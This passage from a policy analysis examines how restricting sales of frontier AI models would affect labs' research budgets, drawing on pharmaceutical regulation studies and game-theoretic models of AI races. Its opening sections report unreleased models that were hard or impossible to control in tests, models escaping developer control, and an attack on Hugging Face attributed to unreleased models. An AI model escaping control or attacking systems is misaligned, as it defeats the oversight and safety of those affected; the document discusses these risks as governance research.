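The withheld model can also help with the research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was heavily using the unreleased Model 2 for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so no government was holding it back. But the example shows that a lab can get considerable value from a model without selling it. The June directive limited even internal use, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

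By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether the companies should stop releasing their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than those on sale and were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources may not be typical of the companies' staff, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

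Keeping a model internal removes the risk that customers misuse it, but the model could still escape its developers' control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. A restriction that covers only sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because unreleased models were responsible for it.

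An internal-only policy, like a government ban, would end direct sales of the lab's best model. Some of Mills's sources suggested that labs could instead offer outsiders products built on such a model, for example in science or business. That would bring in some revenue and let the lab keep control of the model, but it would also take some of the compute back from research.

A lab that keeps doing research while it can't sell its model may also have a much better one ready when the restriction ends. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes a similar problem with rules that delay only large training runs. Researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, so progress may jump when the government approves a run.

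### Proposals to fix the split

Several researchers want to regulate directly how labs divide their compute. The AI Futures Project suggested that labs use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Labs would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so a lab that secretly used this compute to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the system worked.

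In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a more detailed scheme, in which labs would log every job that runs on their chips. The log would record who ran the job, on which chips and for how long, and whether the results feed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Each lab might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capability research, and an outside auditor would check them.

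Their example shows how the split might change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters and monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the lab moves 46 percent of all its compute out of capability research, and about 70 percent of that goes to serving customers. Its revenue could therefore rise while it did less capability research, if customers wanted that much more access. A deployment restriction would make this harder, because the lab would have to use the extra capacity to serve its older models. If too few customers wanted those models, the lab would have to leave chips idle or move more of its compute to safety research.

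In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They thought this delay was probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and were not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

Dean and Larsen also say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if labs try to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent for capability research. It would then progress about 18 percent faster than the cap allows, according to Gan's formula. The lab in the example initially spends 4 percent of its compute on safety and other research, which is less than the error,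 so an auditor might miss a large cut to that work.

The definition of capability research could affect safety work. Dean and Larsen would count any job that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capability research than too little, since labs would otherwise relabel their work to avoid the cap. But under a broad definition, the cap might cover training a model to follow instructions more reliably, and a lab could have to cut that training along with the rest of its capability research.

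## What drug regulation shows about revenue and research

Frontier labs have sold models for only a few years, and the US government began restricting those sales only in 2026, so there is little direct evidence of how a lasting loss of revenue affects a lab's research. There are decades of evidence for drug companies, which, like labs, spend heavily on research before they have anything to sell and rely on later sales to recover the cost. Drug companies can't sell a new product until a regulator approves it.

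The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs in the United States. A company first studies a possible drug in the laboratory, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. It tests whether the drug is safe in small trials and whether it works in larger ones, then applies to sell it. A drug takes about seven years on average from its first human trial to approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH...* (2025).

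### How revenue enters the decision

A simple model of a company's research decision, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1969, appears in a review by Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*. The company spends I on research now and has a probability p(I) of success. If it succeeds, it earns a profit π in the next period. It chooses I to maximize

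p(I) × π / (1 + r) − φ(I)

where r is the rate at which it discounts future money and φ(I) is the full cost of the research, including the cost of raising the money. The company should keep spending until

p′(I) × π / (1 + r) = φ′(I)

The left side is what one more dollar of research adds to expected profit, and the right side is what that dollar costs the company.

A restriction can upset this balance and reduce research in several ways. If the company expects to sell less, π falls. If it must replace lost cash with more expensive outside money, φ′ rises. If approval takes longer, the profit arrives later and is worth less today. Each effect requires different evidence, and most drug studies concern expected sales.

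### Studies of expected revenue

Researchers can't simply compare sales with research, because a good new drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this by using changes in the age of the US population. They defined the potential market for a category of drugs as

M = Σ (u × i)

where i is the total income of an age group, u is the share of that income the group spends on the category, and Σ means adding up all the age groups. They held u fixed, so M could change only because the number or income of people in each age group changed. As the baby boomers grew older, for example, the market shrank for drugs that mostly young people use and grew for those that middle-aged people use.

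They compared these changes with FDA approvals in 33 drug categories from 1970 to 2000. A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 4 percent more new nongeneric drugs, and 4 to 6 percent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market. It was also associated with about 4 percent more actual spending, so research output rose roughly in proportion to actual spending. Filson and colleagues convert the result to an elasticity of 1 to 1.5.

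Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues used a similar demographic method, but with worldwide sales, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014) and found an elasticity of only 0.23. They estimate that one more new drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They consider this plausible because manufacturing and distribution take nearly half of revenue, leaving about $1.25 billion, and accounting studies at the time put the cost of developing a drug at $0.8 billion to $1 billion.

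The Congressional Budget Office uses a model to simulate drug companies' decisions about whether to begin each stage of human trials. In the version Christopher Adams described in 2021, a policy that reduced expected profits by 18 percent led to 8 percent fewer new drugs a year by the third decade, an elasticity of about 0.45.

The table also includes three other studies that Filson and colleagues reviewed. Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood studied the drug benefit that Congress added in 2003 to Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Thomas Abbott and John Vernon simulated price cuts for individual companies. In an earlier paper, Darren Filson simulated competition among companies.

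| Study | Source of the change in revenue | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Aging of the US population | 4–6 for potential market, 1–1.5 for actual market |
| Dubois and colleagues | Demographic change, worldwide sales | 0.23 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug benefit | 2.4–4.7 for first human trials, 2.8 for new drugs |
| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts | 0.6 for small cuts, 1.4 for large ones |
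| Filson | Simulated growth in the number of patients | about 1 |
| CBO model of 2021 | Simulated cut in the highest profits | about 0.45 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from which revenue a study counts. Drug companies earn higher margins in the United States than elsewhere, so losing a dollar of American sales reduces their profits more than losing a dollar of sales in other countries. About 40 percent of the revenue that Dubois and colleagues studied was American. If sales in other countries had no effect on research, their result would imply a US elasticity of 0.23 / 0.4, or 0.58. They also observed sales only from 1997 to 2007 and estimated sales in earlier years from typical sales patterns, which may have biased the elasticity toward zero.

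Estimates also depend on how long researchers measure the response. When expected revenue rises, companies start more projects, but they later cut back as their drugs compete with one another. In Filson's simulation, abolishing price controls in every country almost tripled the number of research programs at first, but the increase settled at about 50 percent. Blume-Kohout and Sood measured only the first few years after the Medicare law, so their high figures may overstate the lasting effect.

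Drug approvals respond to changes in revenue much more slowly than trial starts do. CBO estimated that H.R. 3, an earlier bill to lower drug prices, would cut worldwide revenue from new drugs by 19 percent but lead to only 3 percent fewer new drugs from 2020 to 2029, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *CBO updates model for assessing policy changes on drug innovation*. That is an elasticity of about 0.16 for the first decade. Companies had already begun developing many of the drugs due in those years and had little reason to abandon them.

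Large cuts also do more damage per dollar than small ones, because a small cut stops only the projects that were barely profitable, while a cut that removes all profit stops every project. Abbott and Vernon's elasticity therefore rises from about 0.6 for price cuts of 10 to 25 percent to 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 percent.

CBO's 2021 model assumed that lower revenue would not affect the early research that produces candidates for human trials. Filson and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the model's elasticity too low. In January 2022, CBO changed how the model handles early-stage development.

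Filson and colleagues conclude that a typical long-run elasticity for US revenue is between 0.25 and 1.5. It's unclear from their review where a frontier lab would fall, because high research costs raise the elasticity but barriers to new competitors lower it. Companies protected by such barriers can earn unusually large profits, so they can lose some revenue and still find all their projects worthwhile. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, but that hasn't yet given the independent labs large profits.

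### What happened when Medicare began to negotiate prices

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of some of its best-selling drugs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Additional Information About Drug Price Negotiation and CBO's Simulation Model* (2023) that the law would reduce worldwide revenue from new drugs by 1 to 3 percent and lead to 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of about 1,300. That is a 1 percent fall in the number of new drugs, which implies an elasticity with respect to revenue of between a third and one.

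Early evidence doesn't show a general fall in research. CBO reported that the share of venture capital going to drug companies kept rising after the law passed. A Brookings working paper, *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, compared companies by the share of their 2019 revenue that came from Medicare. Research spending rose faster at companies with a larger share, the opposite of what would be expected if the law had cut research. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports lower drug prices, funded the paper.

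The National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, reached a more worrying conclusion. Its *Do Early Signals Persist* (2026) associates the law with fewer industry-funded trials of drugs already on the market, while government-funded trials of such drugs didn't fall. Monthly starts of cancer trials dropped by 40.7 percent for small-molecule drugs, such as most pills, and by 36.3 percent for biologics, which come from living organisms (Becaris Publishing's *Updated National Pharmaceutical Council analysis finds sustained decline*). But the law gives biologics four more years before a negotiated price can apply, so if the law had caused most of the decline, the two drops should probably have differed more.

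The overall figures may hide differences between companies. So-Yeon Kang of Georgetown University studied industry-sponsored trials from 2015 to 2024 and described the results on Health Affairs' podcast *A Health Podyssey*. Companies whose drugs Medicare had selected for negotiation started fewer new trials, but other companies started enough additional ones to keep the total roughly stable.

Something similar could happen in AI if a government restricts one lab but not its rivals. The restricted lab might cut its research while the industry's total stays about the same. Safety work could still shrink if the restricted lab did much of it, because its rivals would expand whatever research they preferred.

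### Cash in hand

Companies respond to expected revenue before it arrives. Medicare's drug benefit began in 2006, but Blume-Kohout and Sood found that the number of drugs entering human trials was already 26 percent above its expected trend in 2004 and 2005. Similarly, the companies Kang studied started fewer trials before any negotiated price took effect. A lab might therefore change its research plans as soon as a government announces a restriction, before the lab's income falls.

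*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (2022), by Joshua Krieger, Danielle Li and Dimitris Papanikolaou, uses the Medicare benefit to study the effect of cash itself. When Congress created the benefit, some companies had drugs for older patients that would be protected from generic competition for years. Others had similar drugs whose protection was about to end. Both groups could develop new drugs for the same larger market, but the first received much more money from its existing drugs.

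The companies that gained more cash developed more drugs, and more novel ones. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou measured novelty by comparing a drug's molecular structure with those of earlier candidates. The increase appeared even in areas where the Medicare benefit had not made new drugs more profitable. The cash made it easier to finance risky research (Healthcare Economist, 2025).

In *Expected Profits and The Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, David Dranove, Craig Garthwaite and Manuel Hermosilla looked instead at demand. They found little evidence that the larger market for older people's drugs led companies to try scientifically novel approaches. Together, the two papers suggest that companies respond to better sales prospects mostly by doing more research of a familiar kind, while spare cash encourages them to take risks.

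Some safety work is long-term and may never produce anything useful, such as research into detecting deception in much more capable models. If labs behave like drug companies, a loss of cash could hurt such research more than it hurts work on the next product. However, among the publicly traded companies Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou studied, the effect came mainly from those with little cash of their own, so Anthropic, which has very large reserves, would probably respond much less.

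### What approval rules did to research

A release gate affects revenue and also changes what a company must do before it can sell, so a revenue elasticity captures only part of its effect. The best-known case is a 1962 US law, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970.

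Peltzman blamed the law for the fall and concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on his paper, and economists have argued about the result ever since. Peltzman estimated how many useless drugs the old system had allowed from changes in demand for new drugs as doctors gained experience with them. This method understates the law's benefit if doctors are slow to notice that a drug doesn't work.

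It is also hard to know how many new drugs there would have been without the law. Approvals of other new products, mostly combinations or copies of existing drugs, had already fallen from 352 a year in 1955–1958 to 239 in 1959–1962. Companies and doctors became more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Research also became less productive in Britain, which had no comparable rule on effectiveness at the time, though less so than in the United States. The law therefore probably caused part of the fall in new drugs.

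Drug companies' total research spending kept growing during the 1960s, but they spent more on each drug and produced fewer of them. Research spending is therefore a poor measure of how much research achieves. A lab under a release gate might similarly spend more on safety while releasing fewer models.

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to market in the United States waited about seven months longer for approval than the company that followed it. She estimated that such a delay cost more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing the device to market. The delay amounted to 16 to 21 percent of the time the first company could expect to sell its device without competition, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*.

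Companies that had trouble raising money avoided going first. Their share among first entrants was 25 to 52 percent lower than among later entrants. Uncertainty about what an application should contain helped explain the longer reviews, while the newness of the technology explained little. Applicants got through review faster once the FDA published clear guidelines. By the same logic, publishing the classified US standard for AI models might reduce delay without making the test easier, though it could also help labs train their models to pass.

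The benefits of stricter testing can outweigh its drawbacks. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared US and European rules for medical devices and found evidence that the stricter US requirements gave buyers valuable information about quality. In their model, US policy was close to the best possible for buyers and sellers combined, and Europe would have benefited from more testing.

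### The capital cost of delay

A delay costs a company money even if it doesn't reduce later sales, because the company has to wait longer for a return on its spending. For *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (2016), DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen surveyed 10 companies about the costs of 106 drugs. The average approved drug cost $1,395 million in direct spending, including the cost of candidates that failed. After adding a return of 10.5 percent a year above inflation for the time until approval, they put the total at $2,558 million, about 45 percent of which was the cost of waiting.

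At that rate, a further delay of t years multiplies the cost by

(1.105)^t

A nine-month delay would raise the total by 7.8 percent, or about $199 million a drug. In its 2025 analysis, CBO estimated that a nine-month increase in review times would lead to 3 fewer new drugs in the first decade and 10 fewer in each of the next two. That is a lasting reduction of about 2 percent, on top of the one-time wait for drugs already under review. CBO didn't count the sales companies would lose by having less time on the market before patents and other protections expired, so the full effect would probably be larger.

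The capital cost of a short AI review is small by comparison. If a lab spends $1 billion developing a model, a 30-day wait costs it about $8 million at the same rate, or about $22 million if its investors want 30 percent a year. Lost selling time matters far more, since the same 30 days could cost Anthropic an estimated $390 million in sales.

### Safety studies before and after approval

None of these elasticities measures safety spending. Much of a drug company's safety testing is required before it can sell a drug. If it skipped a required trial, it would save the cost of the trial but could not sell the drug. When revenue falls, the company is more likely to cancel entire projects, along with their safety tests. Its total safety spending then falls, but each drug that reaches patients has still gone through the required testing.

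Required tests of AI models could be protected in the same way. A lab that lost revenue might train fewer models, but it would still have to test every one it wanted to sell. Long-term safety research lacks this protection because labs can sell models without doing it.

Studies after approval are a better comparison for safety work that doesn't hold up a sale. The FDA can require a company to keep studying an approved drug, for example if it has a known serious risk (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA*). A company can also agree to do a study that the law doesn't require. Most of these studies go ahead, but many run late. In fiscal year 2024, 70 percent of open required studies and 80 percent of open voluntary ones were on schedule, according to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*. The required studies may have lagged because they are harder.

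A drug's follow-up trial can be on schedule and still take many years. The Harvard professor Jerry Avorn complained in CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed* that the FDA often agrees to generous deadlines. The agency gave the maker of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, nine years to complete its follow-up trial.

However, after five to six years, companies had completed only 54 percent of the studies dating from 2009 and 2010, while 25 percent were delayed or still running and 20 percent had not started (RAPS's *FDA disputes article highlighting lackluster*). FDA officials objected that this count mixed required and voluntary studies and ignored good reasons for delay. Among completed trials in a more recent sample, companies published 94.4 percent of the effectiveness trials but only 75 percent of the safety trials, according to RAPS's *Study: Most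 sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*.

These figures fit the idea that companies take safety work less seriously once they can sell the product, but they don't prove it. Trials after approval can be hard to run, since patients who can already get a drug have less reason to risk receiving a placebo. The rates also don't show whether companies with falling revenue delay more studies than others. DiMasi and colleagues estimate that research after approval adds $312 million to the cost of a drug, about 11 percent of the total with that research included, so a company could save a meaningful amount by delaying it.

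For AI, this is a reason to require the most important safety work before release, or to let the government suspend sales if a lab doesn't finish the work it promised. Either rule would make a lab's income depend on doing the work. However, a lab might then favor short tests over research that takes years, because only the tests would let it start selling sooner.

### Applying a drug elasticity to a lab

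With an elasticity of 0.25, the low end of Filson and colleagues' range, a 10 percent fall in expected revenue lowers research output by about

0.25 × 10 percent = 2.5 percent

At the high end, 1.5, output would fall by 15 percent. If a lab cut its research budget in the same proportion and kept safety's share fixed, its safety spending would also fall by 2.5 to 15 percent. Anthropic's safety research was using compute at a rate of roughly $1.2 billion a year in mid-2026, so the loss would be $30 million to $180 million a year.

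The range for a 10 percent loss applies only if the loss is lasting, because the drug studies mostly measure how companies respond to changes they expect to continue. The June suspension of Fable 5 cost Anthropic an estimated half a percent of a year's revenue. Even if the company expected to lose that much every year, the same range implies that research would fall by only 0.1 to 0.8 percent.

### Where the comparison fails

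Drugs stay on the market far longer than AI models. Patents and other legal protections might keep generic competitors away from a new drug for 12 years. If that protection ends on a fixed date, a nine-month delay uses up about 6 percent of it. When a successor replaces an AI model after six months, a 30-day delay can use up a sixth of the older model's selling time, unless the review delays the successor too.

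Long product lives also make drug research slow to respond. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that companies react to market changes they expect 10 to 20 years ahead. AI labs can move chips between projects much faster, so a restriction could change their research within months. Estimates of how many drugs will reach the market in the 2040s are little help in predicting that kind of adjustment.

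Revenue and profit move together more closely for drugs than for models. Filson and colleagues note that the revenue elasticity of research equals its profit elasticity multiplied by the percentage change in profit that follows a 1 percent change in revenue. If a drug costs almost nothing to make, that percentage change in profit is close to 1. But suppose a lab earns $100 and has committed $30 to the chips that serve its customers. If revenue falls to $90 and the lab can't cancel the chips, the profit available to repay research falls from $70 to $60, or by 14 percent. A profit elasticity of 0.25 would then mean 3.6 percent less research, compared with 2.5 percent if profit had fallen by the same 10 percent as revenue.

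The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is who gets hurt. An unsafe drug mainly harms the people who take it, so patients, doctors and insurers have reason to avoid it, and the company can lose sales and face lawsuits. A dangerous model can harm people who have never used it, for example if someone uses it to attack a hospital's computers. Customers may not pay extra to prevent that, so a lab has less commercial reason than a drug company to keep funding safety work when money is short.

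Less research also has different effects in the two industries. When a drug is never developed, patients who might have benefited from it usually lose out. But slower capability research can reduce risk, as it does in Gan's model. A fall in a lab's total research could therefore leave people safer if safety work kept its funding, or less safe if the lab cut safety work first.

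## What economic models of the safety tax predict

The drug studies measure how one company's research responds to its own sales. They leave out the competitive pressure that frontier labs face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Economists study this problem with game theory. They write down what each lab gains and loses from its choices, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own.

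Economic models of the safety tax can show how a long deployment restriction might change a lab's incentives. But their predictions depend heavily on what they leave out, and most leave out the income that pays for research.

### When caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

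c − s

wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no effect on the risk.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

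Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is that its AI becomes more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

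s × e / µ = 1/2

which gives

s = µ / (2e)

If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team still wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

With n teams, the formula becomes s = µ/(en), capped at 1. Five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. Each team wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

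The risk also depends on what the teams know. With two teams and e equal to 1, a team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/2. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead. For example, if one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.4 when capabilities are private and 0.3 when they are public. With µ equal to 1, averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster.

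| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has to cut corners on safety to have any hope of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to do so to stay ahead. The table also shows that when teams are less averse to losing, publishing every team's capability can be safer than having each team know only its own.

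Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 5), e is 0.5, and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These formulas are exact solutions, but the percentages depend on the chosen values of µ and e. Conclusions about information also differ between models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in 2022 that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

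The teams in the model have no budgets, so it can't show what happens when a lab loses money, but it can represent a rule that limits what the winner may earn. If that rule applies to every lab, losing matters less and e falls. With two teams and public capabilities, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. A restriction on sales could therefore make labs more careful by reducing the reward for winning.

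### When compute becomes more expensive

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a cost in money. Each lab buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety, which follow these formulas:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute the lab uses for performance and safety. B and A measure how productive the lab is at each, while β and α measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The exponent θ describes the safety tax. If θ is positive, a more capable model is harder to make safe.

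A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. Its safety, s, is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 (9 to 1) means a 90 percent chance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if no disaster happens, and each lab loses an amount d if one does.

When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β

Suppose a higher price leads every lab to halve its compute for both uses. Halving safety compute reduces safety, but the weaker models are easier to make safe. Together, these effects multiply s, the odds of avoiding a disaster, by 0.5^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. If θ is only 0.5, they fall by 16 percent. Safety compute halves in both cases, so less safety spending can go with either more or less safety.

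Jensen and colleagues think a significant tradeoff between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they don't estimate θ for real models. They also cite evidence from 2022 that language models trained to be helpful and those trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger, which would favor cheap compute.

A lab that must replace lost revenue with expensive capital effectively pays more for its compute, so the condition on θ gives a rough prediction for a restriction that hurts every lab's finances. A restriction can also reduce the value of winning. In this model, halving the prize has the same effect as doubling both the price of compute and the cost of a disaster, because labs care about those costs only relative to the prize. The higher relative cost of a disaster should make labs more careful. More expensive compute adds to that effect if θ is high and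 works against it if θ is low.

### Which lab should get a subsidy

A government could also make compute cheaper for only one lab. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the subsidized lab gets so far ahead that it can turn its attention to safety. Smaller subsidies may backfire by making the race more intense. The result for large subsidies also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a better model were worth more to the lab even without competition, the lab might keep spending on performance.

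When one lab is better than the other at producing performance, which lab is safer to subsidize depends on θ and on which labs can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, subsidizing the more productive lab is safer whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case with a positive safety tax. If either lab can cause one, subsidizing the more productive lab is safer only when θ is high enough, because a bigger lead then relieves the pressure on the stronger lab. When θ is low, both labs would invest in safety anyway, and a bigger gap mainly leads the weaker lab to invest less in it. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safest.

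Subsidizing the more careful lab does not always improve safety. Jensen and colleagues define a careful lab as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the labs' beliefs differ greatly, it is safer to subsidize the careful lab. Subsidizing a lab that is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety, because its rival cuts corners to keep up. When Jensen and colleagues instead define a careful lab as one that would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidize the less careful lab, because the careful one would compromise less on safety to compete.

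It's hard to predict how a restriction that raises only the leading lab's costs would affect safety. The leader's model would be weaker and so easier to make safe, but the gap between the labs would narrow, which could push both to take more risks.

Jensen and colleagues tested these claims about prices and subsidies by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, and they accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They did not prove any of the claims mathematically.

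### Three labs racing for a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimated how much competition speeds up AI development. The model uses the same takeoff period as Gan's work on dividing compute. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Its payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Π × q + B)

where T is the month when the lab finishes, r is the monthly rate at which it discounts the future, Π is a commercial prize, q is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is the value the lab keeps even if it loses. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs' payoffs. A 12-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

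A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total risk, added up over the takeoff period, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. The term N × r appears because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates but gets the full benefit of finishing earlier. The other term measures what a lab loses when a rival gets ahead. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

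When a rule applies to every lab, no lab falls behind the others by slowing down. The labs together would then accept a month of delay for a risk reduction of only 0.25 percent, which is the monthly discount rate. The table compares several cases.

| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
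| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan proved the formulas for the two thresholds, assuming that each month of delay is worth more when research is faster. The numbers in the table depend on chosen inputs, including the 18 months, the 50 percent research share and the 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan set κ so that racing labs would choose that research share. The 69 months is calculated from these inputs and would change with them. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent.

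Safety's share of compute is 5 percent in all these cases. If a government forced every lab to raise it to 25 percent but left them free to race, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs would respond by putting 75 percent of their compute into capability research, which would undo part of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

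Racing labs would also respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which would offset part of its benefit. If the research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their speed, but only to 66 percent if they sped up. Gan concludes that the safety audits under the White House accord can reduce risk but will not slow the race.

The model can't show how lost sales affect safety funding, because customer revenue does not enter the labs' payoff. The labs put 25 percent of their compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. A ban on serving customers during the takeoff period would therefore change nothing in the model. Real labs that served no customers would soon run short of money, so the model may overestimate how much they would speed up in response to a safety requirement.

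A restriction could still lower the risk of catastrophe by shrinking the prize at the end of the race. If the prize is a quarter rather than half of what the labs could earn, and κ stays the same, racing labs put only 8.4 percent of their compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 48.7 percent, even though no lab spends a larger share of its compute on safety.

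### When labs have less to spend

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

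Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they can expect to gain from building AGI, and more resources make its arrival safer. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of building it is negative, and more resources make its arrival more dangerous. The firms keep racing because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that ...", as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

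The model comes closest to representing lost funding when it cuts every lab's resources. If a deployment restriction had this effect, AGI would arrive later, but it would be more dangerous if only a few labs were competing and safer if many were. The number of labs at which the effect reverses depends on how much they stand to gain from AGI and how dangerous it is, so knowing that the industry has few frontier labs isn't enough to tell which case applies. The model also takes each lab's resources as given, whereas a lab that could replace its lost sales with capital would not have less to spend.

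Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. In the model, a public project that puts safety first could also help, because it could lead private firms to be more careful.

### Whether rivals follow one lab's restraint

A restriction on one lab reduces the overall danger more if its rivals slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals would slow down if the lab could convince them that it will stay slow and careful. This can leave every firm better off.

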